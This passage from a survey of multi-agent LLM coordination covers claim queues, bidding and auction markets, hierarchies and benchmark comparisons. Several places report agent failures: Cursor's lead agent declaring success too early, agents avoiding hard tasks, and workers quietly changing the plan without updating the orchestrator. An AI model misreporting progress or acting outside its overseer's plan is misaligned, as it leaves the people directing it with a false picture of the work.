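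A lock doesn't stop two agents from doing the same work if the board lists it under two names, such as "write the route planner" and "implement delivery routing". DeLM ignores only capitalisation and spacing when it compares titles, so it relies on agents to catch other duplicates by reading what their peers are doing. In one run, two agents began tuning the same five measurements of an optical device. One saw the other's entry in the log, stopped its search and returned to a different part of the design.

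### How well DeLM performed

Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work in a live command line, and ten from DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering benchmark. They chose tasks that took a single agent at least 15 minutes on Terminal-Bench and 10 on DeepSWE, because agents have little time to help each other on short tasks. They compared DeLM with systems including Anthropic's Claude Code, with and without subagents, and AOrchestra, a research system whose orchestrator creates subagents as needed. All the designs below used Claude Opus 5.5, and the figures are averages over three runs.

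| Design | Terminal-Bench score | Time | Cost per task | DeepSWE score | Time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 81.7% | 131 min | $20.31 | 71.7% | 50 min | $12.01 |
| Claude Code with subagents | 80.0% | 139 min | $30.88 | 50.0% | 57 min | $19.83 |
| AOrchestra | 76.7% | 157 min | $24.22 | 73.3% | 47 min | $12.11 |
| DeLM, two agents | 93.3% | 65 min | $17.91 | 88.3% | 33 min | $12.15 |
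| DeLM, four agents | 89.2% | 53 min | $29.98 | 90.8% | 32 min | $24.49 |

Two DeLM agents were faster and more accurate than a single agent, at a similar or lower cost. The cost advantage depends on the model. With GPT-6 Astra, two agents scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench at $13.65 per task, while OpenAI's Codex tool scored 71.7% at $9.01.

DeLM saves time mainly because its agents rarely wait. On one Terminal-Bench task, Claude Code's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its subagents. Four DeLM agents spent 2% of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times faster.

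Some of the central designs' poor results may come from how Mao and colleagues set them up. They turned on Claude Code's subagents by adding one sentence to the prompt. On DeepSWE, the main agent often delayed its final submission while waiting for subagents, and some of these runs failed because Claude Code stops after ten idle minutes by default. A builder could change that limit or tell the main agent to submit earlier.

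DeLM's agents, by contrast, had long instructions on dividing work, checking it and deciding when to submit, which may explain part of DeLM's accuracy gain over a single agent. That gain was 11.7 percentage points with Claude and 13.3 with GPT-6 Astra. When Mao and colleagues removed one coordination feature at a time from the two-agent version, accuracy on the same tasks fell by at most 3.3 points, but speed fell to between 0.82 and 1.09 times that of a single agent. This is good evidence that coordination makes DeLM faster, but weaker evidence that it makes DeLM more accurate. Giving a single agent the same instructions on checking would help to show how much of the gain comes from them.

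Showing each agent what the others were doing mattered most for speed. Without this information, two agents were slower than one because they claimed overlapping work and found out too late.

The fairest comparison with a central design, AOrchestra, is on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Two DeLM agents using Gemini 3 Flash solved 63.7% of the tasks, while AOrchestra solved 55.3% with the same model and at the same cost of $0.24 per task. DeLM also ran on AOrchestra's software, so fewer other differences could explain the gap.

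Adding agents can reduce accuracy. On Terminal-Bench, four agents scored lower than two with both models. Mao and colleagues attribute this to each agent building less of its own solution, so that a fault in one shared component can spoil several submissions. More agents helped under a fixed deadline. Given two hours to rebuild the program ctags from scratch, Claude Code alone passed 34.3% of the tests, two DeLM agents passed 41.1% and four passed 53.3%, though four agents can also use far more computation in that time than one.

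### Abandoned claims, unclaimed work and finishing

An agent that crashes could leave its work claimed forever. DeLM tracks whether each agent is still running, and once an agent has stopped, the others may build the missing piece themselves. An agent that is running but stuck is harder to handle, because DeLM instructs the others to respect its claim. Agents with nothing else to do wait at most 25 seconds before reconsidering, but they may decide to wait again.

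Time-limited claims handle both cases. The board reopens an item unless its owner renews the claim before it expires. The firm's program takes 40 minutes to write, so a 30-minute claim without renewal would expire while the coding agent was still working, and the general agent might start a second version. A ten-minute claim that the coding agent renews after each step avoids this. The board should also reject results from an agent that has lost its claim, or an old version could replace a newer one.

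Agents may never claim some tasks. Every agent might leave the proof for one that seems better at mathematics, or prefer the easier items on the board. The firm could assign any task that has been open for 15 minutes to the general agent, and alert a person if the general agent can't do it. In DeLM, each agent has to meet all the original task's requirements before it submits, so an agent that finds a required part missing has to build it.

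It's also hard to tell when the whole job is finished. Even if every item on the board is done, an agent could be about to add another. One solution is to let an agent add items only while it has an unfinished claim. Then, once every item is done, no agent can add more.

DeLM has no test for the whole job, because each agent submits its own solution when it judges it ready. That wouldn't suit the firm, whose mathematics agent can't write the program. The firm could instead post a final item, "combine and check", that opens when all the other items are done. The agent that claims it would confirm that the program and the proof use the same method.

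### Which parts stay central

Google's coding tool, Antigravity, offers a similar design as a preview feature. The documentation page *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board. A central verifier then checks their work, as the arbiter did in Anthropic's vulnerability search.

DeLM has no central checker, and its instructions forbid agents from posting separate testing or review jobs. A central checker can catch a mistake that several agents have copied from one another, but finished work may have to wait for it. The firm's existing testing agent could be that checker without assigning any tasks.

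| System | What decides who takes a task | What stays central |
|---|---|---|
| AgentNet | The agent holding the task | The choice of the first agent |
| DeLM | The agent that claims the task | The queue and the log |
| Antigravity's swarm mode | The agents, using a message board | The board and the verifier |
| *Symphony-Coord* | A router for each task | The choice of agent and the learning from results |

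DeLM comes closest to having no central decision point. Its queue determines which agent claimed an item first, but not which agent is most suitable. AgentNet ranks all the agents to decide where a new task starts, and only later decisions are local. A builder could remove this ranking by letting tasks arrive at any agent, as they do in DEALS.

In *Symphony-Coord*, the central router first shortlists agents for each part of a task by skill, past success and recent reliability. It then scores each shortlisted agent by adding its predicted result to a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the router collects evidence. Suppose the coding agent has a predicted result of 0.80 and a bonus of 0.05, while a new agent has 0.70 and 0.20. The new agent scores 0.90 against the coding agent's 0.85, so it gets the work, which gives the router more evidence about it.

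On 100 medical questions, a single agent scored 51%. Always picking the top agent on a shortlist raised this to 74%, and adding the learned choice raised it to 79%. The full system, which also splits questions into parts, reached 86%. Most of the gain from routing therefore came from a fixed rule that needs no learning while the system runs.

Running the same method inside each agent would decentralise the routing, but each router would then learn only from the tasks it had sent. After 1,000 tasks, a central router would have 1,000 results to learn from, while five local routers with equal shares would have 200 each. To learn as quickly, the local routers would need to exchange results, which adds back some of the communication a builder may have hoped to avoid.

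## Letting agents bid for tasks

Agents can also compete for tasks by bidding. Each agent estimates how well, how cheaply or how soon it could do a task, and the agent with the best bid gets it. A bid can reflect the details of a particular task, unlike AgentNet's general skill ratings or DeLM's first-come queue.

### The contract net protocol

The computer scientist Reid Smith described the classic version in 1980, as a way for networked computers to share out a problem. In Smith's *contract net protocol*, the agent that needs something done manages that task in four steps:

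1. **Announce.** The manager describes the task to the other agents.
2. **Bid.** Agents that could do the task send offers.
3. **Award.** The manager picks an offer, and its sender becomes the contractor.
4. **Report.** The contractor does the work and returns the result.

Suppose the firm's coding agent has finished the route planner and announces a new task, proving the planner's running time. The mathematics agent offers a machine-checked proof in 30 minutes, and the general agent offers an attempt in 50 minutes. The coding agent picks the mathematics agent, which could then announce part of the proof as a task for other agents to bid on.

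This routing is decentralised because each agent awards only the tasks it announces. If one auctioneer announced every task and picked every winner, assignment would be central even though the agents bid. Some of the systems below come close to that.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the protocol to language models. A busy agent quotes a longer time, so other agents win the task, and the manager announces the task again if the contractor fails. *COALESCE* (2025) warns that language models fit the protocol imperfectly, because their skills are hard to quantify and their results are uncertain. For example, a language model can't predict whether it will find a proof as exactly as a computer can report its free memory.

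Collecting bids also takes computation. *Agora* (2026), an auction system for language-model agents, makes one extra model call per task for each eligible agent. Twelve coding tasks and five eligible agents would require 60 calls before any work began. Asking only a shortlist of agents to bid reduces the number of calls.

### Why a market could assign tasks better

The main argument for bidding is that agents have information about their own skills and costs that a central planner lacks. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) expresses this in a simple model with two agents, one better but more expensive than the other.

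Suppose a finished coding task is worth $10 to the firm. The general agent costs $1 per attempt and can do 60% of the tasks. The coding agent costs $3 and can do 80%, and its successes are independent of the general agent's.

| Rule | Tasks finished | Average cost | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the general agent | 60% | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Always use the coding agent | 80% | $3.00 | $5.00 |
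| Have both attempt every task | 92% | $4.00 | $5.20 |
| Use the cheapest agent that can do the task | 92% | $1.56 | $7.64 |

An auction achieves the result in the last row if each agent can correctly predict whether it can do a task. The general agent then wins every task it can do, the coding agent wins the harder tasks that only it can do, and neither attempts the rest.

Real agents won't know this for certain, but Fradkin and Krishnan point out that a rough forecast can still help if it adds to what the buyer already knows. If the coding agent forecasts 80% for every task, the firm learns nothing from the bids that isn't already in its records.

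A firm that owns all its agents can inspect their logs, so the agents may hold little information that the firm lacks. Still, an agent that has just read the login code may be able to repair it with less work than its past average suggests. The case for bidding is stronger when the agents belong to different companies, which may not share their costs or methods.

### Training agents to bid

A team of Minecraft agents learned to bid for turns through *market-based post-training*, a method developed by Xu and colleagues, and earned more by bidding than with AgentNet's routing. The team consists of a Logger, a Miner and a Smith, each with its own copy of a language model. On every turn, each agent bids a number from 0 to 1, and the highest bidder acts. If all three bid zero, no one acts.

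The bids also determine how the agents share credit for rewards. If r is the reward on turn t and b is the winning bid, the value v that reaches the agent acting on that turn is:

v_t = r_t + b_(t+1) v_(t+1)

The agent keeps (1 − b_t)v_t as credit and passes the rest back to whichever agent acted before it. The calculation starts from the last turn, which has no later value to add. Here is an example with three turns:

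| Turn | Agent | Reward | Winning bid | Value | Credit kept | Passed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logger | 1 | 0.4 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | Miner | 2 | 0.5 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Smith | 10 | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The Smith earns the largest reward by making the pickaxe, but keeps only a fifth of it because it bid 0.8. Most of the credit goes to the Miner and the Logger, who supplied the iron and wood for it. No one acted before the Logger, so the 2.4 it passes back disappears.

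Training then makes an agent's actions more likely if they earned more credit than that agent's average, and less likely if they earned less.

The agents learn to bid by a different method, which compares two versions of the same game. Suppose the Logger wins a turn with a bid of 0.6 against the Miner's 0.5. The training software returns the game to that turn and samples up to three new bids from the Logger, stopping if one falls below 0.5. The Miner then acts instead, and the game continues to its end. If this version earns more reward from that turn onwards, training makes the Logger's lower bid more likely in that situation. If it earns less, training favours the original bid.

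This comparison uses the whole team's reward, so the Logger learns to bid low when another agent should act, even if it loses credit. In an ordinary market, each seller would try to maximise its own profit.

The method also requires tasks that the software can replay from the middle. That is easy in Minecraft, but the firm can't take back an email to a supplier, so it would have to train its agents on simulated tasks or on copies of its systems.

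### What the trained bidders achieved

Xu and colleagues compared their teams with single agents trained by reinforcement learning. They used new Minecraft worlds, new routes for a simulated robot and new research questions:

| Test | Single trained agent | Three bidding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, average reward | 20.3 | 41.5 |
| Robot navigation, average reward | 0.52 | 1.23 |
| Research questions, correct answers | 9.0% | 21.0% |

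Both designs used the same amount of computation in training, including for bids. The amounts were not matched in use, because a team needs three bids before every action. The models were small, with 4 billion parameters in Minecraft and 8 billion in navigation. Larger models might gain less from splitting the roles.

In the Minecraft comparison that included AgentNet's routing and turn-taking, the best alternative to bidding was Graph-of-Agents, which earned 25.4. The agents in this comparison had all trained with bidding, but a team trained from the start to take turns did no better, reaching about 15, compared with about 42 for a bidding team given the same training computation.

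Another team used bidding to choose which agent acted but shared credit at random, and reached about 31. Bidding therefore seems to help both by choosing the right agent and by sharing credit sensibly.

Taking turns is a weak baseline in this game because the Smith has little to do until the others have gathered materials. A stronger baseline would be a central language model that reads the state of the game and chooses the next agent. The main comparisons don't include one, so they are good evidence that trained bidding beats fixed turns but don't show whether it beats central orchestration.

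The agents also needed reinforcement learning to bid well. When they combined their bids from before this training with fully trained actions, they earned 27.2, which is within the margin of error of the 23.8 they earned by taking turns.

Xu and colleagues also made agents randomly unavailable in Minecraft. When each agent had a 90% chance of dropping out, a team of three earned about 19, and a team of twelve, with four copies of each agent, earned about 33. If the dropouts are independent, the chance that at least one Miner is available is 10% in the small team and 34% in the large one. The test shows the value of spare copies, which an orchestrator's workers could also have, but it doesn't compare bidding with a central design.

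The bidding rule comes from an earlier system, Economy of Minds, which leaves the models unchanged and uses the market to improve their prompts and remove agents that run out of money. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auction.

### Buying and reselling unfinished work

Agents can also trade a task while it is in progress. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) presents a market in which an agent buys an unfinished task, does one step and sells the result to the next agent. The agent that finishes the task collects the final reward.

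Suppose a correct report on a supplier is worth $1. The research agent buys the question for $0.30, spends $0.10 on finding documents and sells them to the general agent for $0.70. The general agent spends $0.05 on writing the report and collects the $1. The research agent profits by $0.30 and the general agent by $0.25. Good documents sell for more because they make a correct report more likely, so the research agent has a reason to find them.

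Bidding fails without competition. If the general agent is the only possible buyer, it can offer $0.01 for the documents. The research agent then loses money and stops taking part. Gemp and colleagues simulated a network of translators and found that with only one agent for each pair of languages, prices collapsed and the agents went bankrupt one after another. With several competing agents per pair, the market settled on the cheapest route. Two of the four bidding methods tested needed more than two competitors per pair to work reliably.

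The firm has only one mathematics agent, so it could have the same problem with proofs. But because it owns all five agents and doesn't mind which of them makes a profit, it can program them to bid their honest estimates.

The researchers then tested the market with language models. In News Market, a benchmark they built, the agents search four separate document collections to answer a question. HotpotQA questions require facts from two of ten paragraphs. Each cell in the table gives the success rate and the cost per task in US cents:

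| Test | Market of small-model agents | Single agent, same small model | Single agent, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Market | 73.4%, 0.102¢ | 48.4%, 0.035¢ | 78.8%, 1.060¢ |
| HotpotQA | 85.0%, 0.344¢ | 84.8%, 0.042¢ | 91.2%, 1.677¢ |

The market came close to the larger model's performance on News Market at about a tenth of the cost, but on HotpotQA it was no more accurate than the single small agent and cost eight times as much.

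Most of that extra cost came from a central component, a language model called the assessor. It rates how relevant each agent is to the current state of the task, and a small neural network turns the rating into a bid. The assessor accounted for almost half of the market's cost on News Market and about 94% on HotpotQA. Its ratings also determine much of the routing, since the bids are based on them.

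The market's score also depends on how agents learn to bid. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, the market scored only 40.0% on News Market, lower than the single agent. The 73.4% came from a method that learns a task's value separately from how far to bid below it.

Gemp and colleagues also compared their market with an orchestrator on competition mathematics problems. In the market, agents bid to write a solution, check it, improve it or submit it. The market solved 74.8% of the problems and the orchestrator 72.6%, with a similar number of improvement steps. The market was trained on practice problems, while the orchestrator only followed a prompt, so the training may explain the small gap.

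In this design only one agent works on a task at a time, so the firm couldn't use it to do the proof and the programming of the delivery-route task in parallel.

### When the best agent loses the auction

In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays its own bid. Agents therefore bid less than a task is worth to them, and the best agent can lose by bidding too low. Suppose a task would produce $10 of value after costs if the coding agent did it, and $8 if the general agent did. If the coding agent bids $6 and the general agent bids $7, the general agent wins and the firm gets $2 less value.

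Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, calculate that the auction achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. They assume that each agent knows its own expected value and that none could gain by changing its bidding strategy.

Competition raises this guarantee. If a second agent always values the task at a fraction α or more of the average top value, the minimum becomes:

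(1 − 1/e) + α/e

With α = 0.5, the guarantee is about 82%, but this requires reliable competition. If two agents reach 90% of the average top value on only nine tasks out of ten, the guarantee falls back to about 63%. With four such agents, it is about 74%.

These are worst-case losses. Losses were often much smaller when Trivedi and colleagues simulated auctions with data on real language models. For most builders, the bigger risk is probably that agents misjudge their own value, a possibility the calculation excludes.

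### Markets with subcontractors

*Markets, Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the original contract net. As Gemp and colleagues describe it, agents compete to offer the lowest price for a job, and the winner can hire others for parts of it. The agents estimate only their own costs, while a single model estimates the value of the work, so the judgement of quality is centralised even though the winning agents decide how to divide the job.

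Several of the same researchers had presented a similar market in a poster, *Dispersed Knowledge, Decentralized Decisions* (Haoyang Li, Songwei Li, Xiao Liu and colleagues, 2025). Each job has a separate language model that chooses the winning bidder by price and reputation. The winner compares the cost of doing each part itself with the cost of hiring another agent. After finishing a job, an agent can also sell others a licence to use what it learned.

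In a simulation, agents that bid for tasks completed more of them than agents assigned tasks by a central planner. A simulation can give agents accurate knowledge of their own skills, but language models have to estimate theirs, so this result is weak evidence about how well bidding would work for them.

### Can agents predict their own success?

Fradkin and Krishnan asked six language models to forecast whether they would solve each of 93 software repairs, and how many tokens they would use. They then compared the forecasts with actual attempts:

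| Model | Average forecast of success | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

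The models were about equally good at the repairs but differed widely in confidence. All of them underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of 31.

A forecast that is right on average can still be useless for routing, because the router needs to know which tasks an agent will fail. Only the two Claude models predicted success on individual tasks better than guessing the average success rate every time, and they were only slightly better. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a builder should test their forecasts before relying on their bids.

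### How bad forecasts misroute work

Fradkin and Krishnan converted each forecast into a bid, the lowest payment for success at which the agent would expect to break even. If p is the forecast chance of success, the bid is:

(cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

Suppose an attempt costs $0.10 and a failure costs the agent a $2 penalty. Gemini forecasts a 92.9% chance of success on average, so it would bid $0.26. GPT-5.2 forecasts 63.2%, so it would bid $1.32. Gemini would win every time, even though both succeed 80.6% of the time and should bid about $0.61.

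In the researchers' simulation, where each model bid alone against a random price limit between $0 and $1, underconfidence cost more than overconfidence. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and made the largest profit of the six models, because it succeeded often enough to make most of its wins worthwhile. GPT-5.2 won 5.4% and earned less than one cent per task, when perfect knowledge of its own abilities would have earned it 38.5 cents.

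Overconfidence does more harm when models compete for the same task. In a later test in which all six models bid, Gemini's high forecasts won it tasks that other models were better suited to.

### Repairing the bids

A simple fix is to show each model its own record. Fradkin and Krishnan added a short summary to the prompt with the model's success rate on the other tasks, its past confidence and how much it usually underestimated its token use. The models' average forecast of their success rate rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%. But average auction profit hardly changed, from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task. The summary corrected the models' general confidence but did little to help them predict which tasks they would fail.

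The buyer can also correct the forecasts. If the coding agent forecast a 90% chance of success on each of 50 past tasks but solved only 35, the buyer can treat the agent's next forecast of 90% as 70%. *Agora* likewise corrects each agent's confidence before subtracting a penalty for price and slowness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends including an agent's success rate on similar tasks in its bid.

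All these repairs require a trusted record of results, which is simple to keep for the firm's own agents but harder for agents run by other companies. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) points out that existing protocols for communication between agents don't adequately separate an agent's claims about itself from claims that someone else has verified. A buyer could therefore mistake an unverified claim for a verified one.

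### Bidding against a central router

Fradkin and Krishnan also had the six models bid for 50 repairs and then carry them out. A fixed formula scored the bids, so the choice was central but used the agents' own forecasts. If the first model failed, a different one could make a second attempt. In another version, one call to GPT-5.2-pro replaced the bids and the formula, assigning the work based on the tasks, the list of workers, their expected costs and their reputations.

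| How the system chose a model | Repairs solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Always GPT-5.2 | 24 |
| Bids, first run | 29 |
| Bids, second run | 23 |
| Bids with forecasts based on past results | 28 |
| Central language-model router | 27 |

The two runs with ordinary bids differ by six repairs, which is as large as any difference between the methods, so the test can't show whether bidding or central routing is better. It does suggest that a builder should improve the agents' tools first, because GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the same repairs when it had a command line and could run tests.

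The Strange Loop Canon essay *Why Coase needs Hayek*, by one of the MarketBench researchers, reports a smaller experiment that favoured the market. Three designs attempted 15 coding, reasoning and writing tasks. The market and a single model tied on quality, with an average score of 7.2 out of 10, but the market spent $1.34 on the whole set and the single model $1.69. An orchestrator with three workers scored 6.7 and spent $5.33.

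The market's clearest lead was on the reasoning tasks, and the essay attributes this to a second model being able to retry after the first had failed. An orchestrator can do that without bidding. Before building an auction, the firm could have its existing orchestrator send each failed task to a different model.

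## Combining central planning with local decisions

A builder can keep some decisions with an orchestrator and leave others to the agents. For the delivery-route task, one agent could write the plan while the others choose which parts to take.

| Mixture | Who splits the task | Who assigns the parts | Who checks and combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central plan, local choices | Lead agent | Workers claim parts | Lead agent |
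| Team leads under a top planner | Top planner, then each lead | Each lead, within its part | Leads check their workers, and the planner combines |
| Orchestrator whose workers message each other | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Orchestrator |

Letting workers message each other leaves all three decisions central and changes only how information flows.

### A central plan with local choices

In Anthropic's agent teams, an experimental feature of Claude Code, workers claim tasks from a lead agent's list. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the lead can also assign a task directly. If a task depends on others, no worker can claim it until those are complete. At the firm, no worker could claim "prove the running time" until the research agent had chosen a method.

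A builder can also add a program that runs whenever a worker marks a task complete and rejects the change if a test fails. This keeps the check central without giving the lead more to read.

Workers sometimes forget to mark a task complete, which blocks every task that depends on it. The lead sometimes starts doing the work itself or decides too early that the team has finished. Anthropic recommends a single agent or ordinary subagents for work with many dependencies. The delivery-route task is a poor fit for this design because three of its four parts have to wait for another part.

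### Workers that message each other

This mixture is called the hybrid topology. In the central version tested in *Agents that Matter* (2026), workers receive messages only from the lead agent, while in the hybrid version they also receive each other's findings between rounds. The lead works the same way in both, so comparing them can measure the effect of sharing findings.

Direct messages between agents could help the firm when a short report to the orchestrator leaves something out. For example, the research agent could message the mathematics agent about the method's limit of 20 stops per van.

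Workers may change the plan among themselves without updating the orchestrator. If the coding and mathematics agents agree to switch methods, the orchestrator's ledger will still list the old method, and the testing agent may check the program against the wrong requirements. A sensible rule is to let workers share findings freely but let only the orchestrator change the plan.

### Team leads under a top planner

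Team leads reduce the number of channels any one agent must handle. If ten leads manage ten workers each, the top planner has ten channels and each lead has eleven, whereas a single orchestrator would have 100. But information passes through another layer of summaries, where details can get lost.

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. The planner divides a task into a tree of subtasks and assigns each lowest-level subtask to its own orchestrator, which directs up to three workers at a time. The planner splits a subtask only after it has the results that the subtask depends on. At the firm, it would plan the programming in detail only after the research agent had chosen a method.

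Deng and colleagues compared this system with simpler designs that used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The benchmarks below cover difficult web searches, chemistry questions and physics research tasks. The physics score is the average percentage of marking criteria that an answer meets.

| Design | BrowseComp | SUPERChem | PRL-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 73.9% | 65.2% | 36.1 |
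| One orchestrator with subagents | 87.3% | 68.8% | 35.8 |
| Planner with team leads | 89.7% | 73.4% | 46.0 |

On web searches, most of the gain came from adding one orchestrator, and the second layer added only 2.4 percentage points. On physics, one orchestrator did no better than a single agent, while two layers scored about ten points higher. Some of these gains may come from extra computation, since the two-layer system started an average of 21 workers for each web question it got right and 48 for each one it got wrong.

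The researchers also tested the system on 200 web questions with one feature removed at a time. It got five fewer answers right when a single agent replaced each team lead, and three fewer when the planner split the whole task at the start. These differences are too small to be strong evidence about accuracy. Splitting the task at the start also raised the median time from 25 to 30 minutes, because the planner couldn't use early findings to narrow later searches.

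### How Cursor arrived at a hierarchy

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried several designs for building a web browser with hundreds of agents. In the first design, which had no leader, agents chose their own work and recorded it in a shared file. They often forgot to release their locks on the file, and twenty agents did only as much work as one to three. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* adds that a version without locks was more robust, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

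DeLM also has no leader, but its software manages the locks, and it did well in tests with two to four agents. Cursor's experience is therefore stronger evidence against having agents manage locks than against letting them claim tasks. Agents avoiding hard tasks is a more serious problem because better locks can't fix it.

Cursor later put one agent in charge of planning, starting workers, reviewing and merging their code, and deciding when the job was done. This agent sometimes stopped its workers, did their work itself or declared success too early. Lin attributes these failures to the agent having too many roles.

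In Cursor's final design, a top planner splits the project and gives large areas to subplanners, which can split them again. Workers pick up the resulting tasks, so assignment is decentralised, although splitting is not. Each worker reports to the planner that created its task. Cursor also removed an agent that had to approve and merge all the code, because it became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers.

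Planners can also interfere with each other. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes an attempt to rebuild the SQLite database from its manual. Planners in an older version of Cursor's system duplicated each other's work, and the run produced three separate SQL packages and more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours. A newer version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Its planners record design decisions in shared documents and must not give two subplanners the same question to decide. Cursor changed its reviews and merging software at the same time, so it is unclear how much these rules helped.

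A hierarchy also lets a builder pay for a strong model only where it matters most. The SQLite project cost $10,565 when GPT-5.5 did everything, but $1,339 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and the cheaper Composer 2.5 carried out the plan. Both teams eventually passed the full test suite.

### How much power to give the checker

A checker can comment on a worker's output or force the worker to revise it. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, compared the two by having teams of agents write business reports on 43 gaming laptops. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, and all teams used the same models and worker prompts. In one version the manager could only comment, and in the other it could demand up to two revisions.

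A panel of five language models rated the reports slightly more useful when the manager could only comment, with an average score of 4.72 out of 5, compared with 4.62 when the manager had more power. Teams whose manager had more power also used 51.5% more tokens, and their reports had 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". The first drafts did not show this difference, so the extra hedging probably came from the revisions.

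*OrgAgent* (2026) reports the opposite result: a company-style hierarchy generally beat flat teams, most clearly on the question-answering benchmarks MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0. Agachan and colleagues suggest that forced revision helps when the manager can verify the work. Their experiment doesn't test this, but it is a reasonable rule for the firm. Under it, the testing agent could reject a program that fails a test but could only comment on a supplier report, because it has no clear standard for judging whether the report is correct.

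### Adding agents to a fixed workflow

Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a more limited form of local choice. The developer sets the stages of the work, and each agent chooses which of up to three other agents should work next. For example, a tester can return a program to the agent that wrote it or pass it on.

They ran teams of different sizes on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. These are the results with GPT-5-mini:

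| Agents | Tasks solved | Output tokens compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 1 times |
| 3 | 34.1% | 2 times |
| 5 | 34.8% | 2.4 times |
| 7 | 31.5% | 4.2 times |

Five agents solved about five more tasks than a single agent did. With seven agents, an average of 50 tasks per run exceeded the time limit, compared with about three with one agent. The time limit may explain much of the drop at that size. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, teams of every size solved about 10% of tasks.

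Agents made little use of their freedom to send work back. In 70% of the five-agent attempts with GPT-5-mini, the work passed through every stage without being returned. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of adding stages than about local decisions. Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents accept earlier agents' interpretations too readily, and recommend telling checkers to look actively for faults.

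Adding agents didn't make the results more reliable either. At every team size, of the tasks GPT-5-mini solved at least once, it solved fewer than half in every run.

### The Degrees of Freedom study

Peng and colleagues built a system with a single setting, d, that runs from central coordination at 0 to decentralised coordination at 1. At d = 0, a central controller receives the whole task, plans it, chooses workers and reviews their results. At d = 1, the whole task goes to AgentNet, whose agents execute, split or forward it.

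Between these ends, a coordinator splits the task and sends each part at random to either the central controller or AgentNet. The chance that a part goes to AgentNet is q:

- If d is above 0 and at most 0.5, the parts are small and q = 2d.
- If d is above 0.5 and below 1, the parts are larger and q = 2d − 1.

At both d = 0.25 and d = 0.75, the coordinator splits the task into parts and sends half of them to AgentNet, but it makes the parts larger at d = 0.75. The share sent to AgentNet drops abruptly just above the midpoint, from every part at d = 0.5 to only one in 5,000 at d = 0.5001.

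At every intermediate setting, a central coordinator splits the task and combines the answers. The settings differ in how finely the coordinator splits the task and in who assigns and checks the work within each part.

Every test used the same five agents, all running Qwen3-Next-80B. The agents started with different skill ratings, but because they shared a model, the study provides little evidence about the value of routing work to real specialists.

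Peng and colleagues tested fifteen values of d on five benchmarks, repeating the whole sweep three times, with agents that had already practised on BBH puzzles. They also ran two sweeps of a sixth case, which repeated MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, with agents that had practised on other MMLU-Pro questions. The scores below are the average share of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Central, d = 0 | Decentralised, d = 1 | Best score | Best d |
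|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.217 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 1 |
| AIME | 0.619 | 0.481 | 0.667 | 0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, after BBH practice | 0.662 | 0.841 | 0.856 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, after MMLU-Pro practice | 0.705 | 0.643 | 0.848 | 0.25 and 0.5001 |
| RBench-T | 0.558 | 0.554 | 0.730 | 0.5001 |
| SMFR | 0.243 | 0.042 | 0.411 | 0.0001 |

### Does mixing explain the gains?

An intermediate setting was best in five of the six cases, but thirteen of the fifteen settings are intermediate, so chance would produce about the same result if all fifteen were equally good. The size of the lead is more informative. On RBench-T and SMFR, the best setting beat both extremes by about 17 percentage points, far more than the difference between repeated runs. The 1.5-point lead on MMLU-Pro after BBH practice could easily be chance.

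Most of the best settings also barely mix the two methods. At d = 0.5 AgentNet handles all the parts, while at 0.0001 and 0.5001 the central controller handles nearly all of them. The best AIME setting sends 20% of parts to AgentNet, but it beats d = 0.5001 by less than one question out of 90. Peng and colleagues caution that their results don't show that mixing caused the gains.

Splitting the task is a more likely explanation. The BBH results show how much it mattered:

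| What the agents received | All or nearly all central | All or nearly all decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| The whole task | 0.217 | 0.953 |
| Small parts | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| Larger parts | 0.747 | 0.887 |

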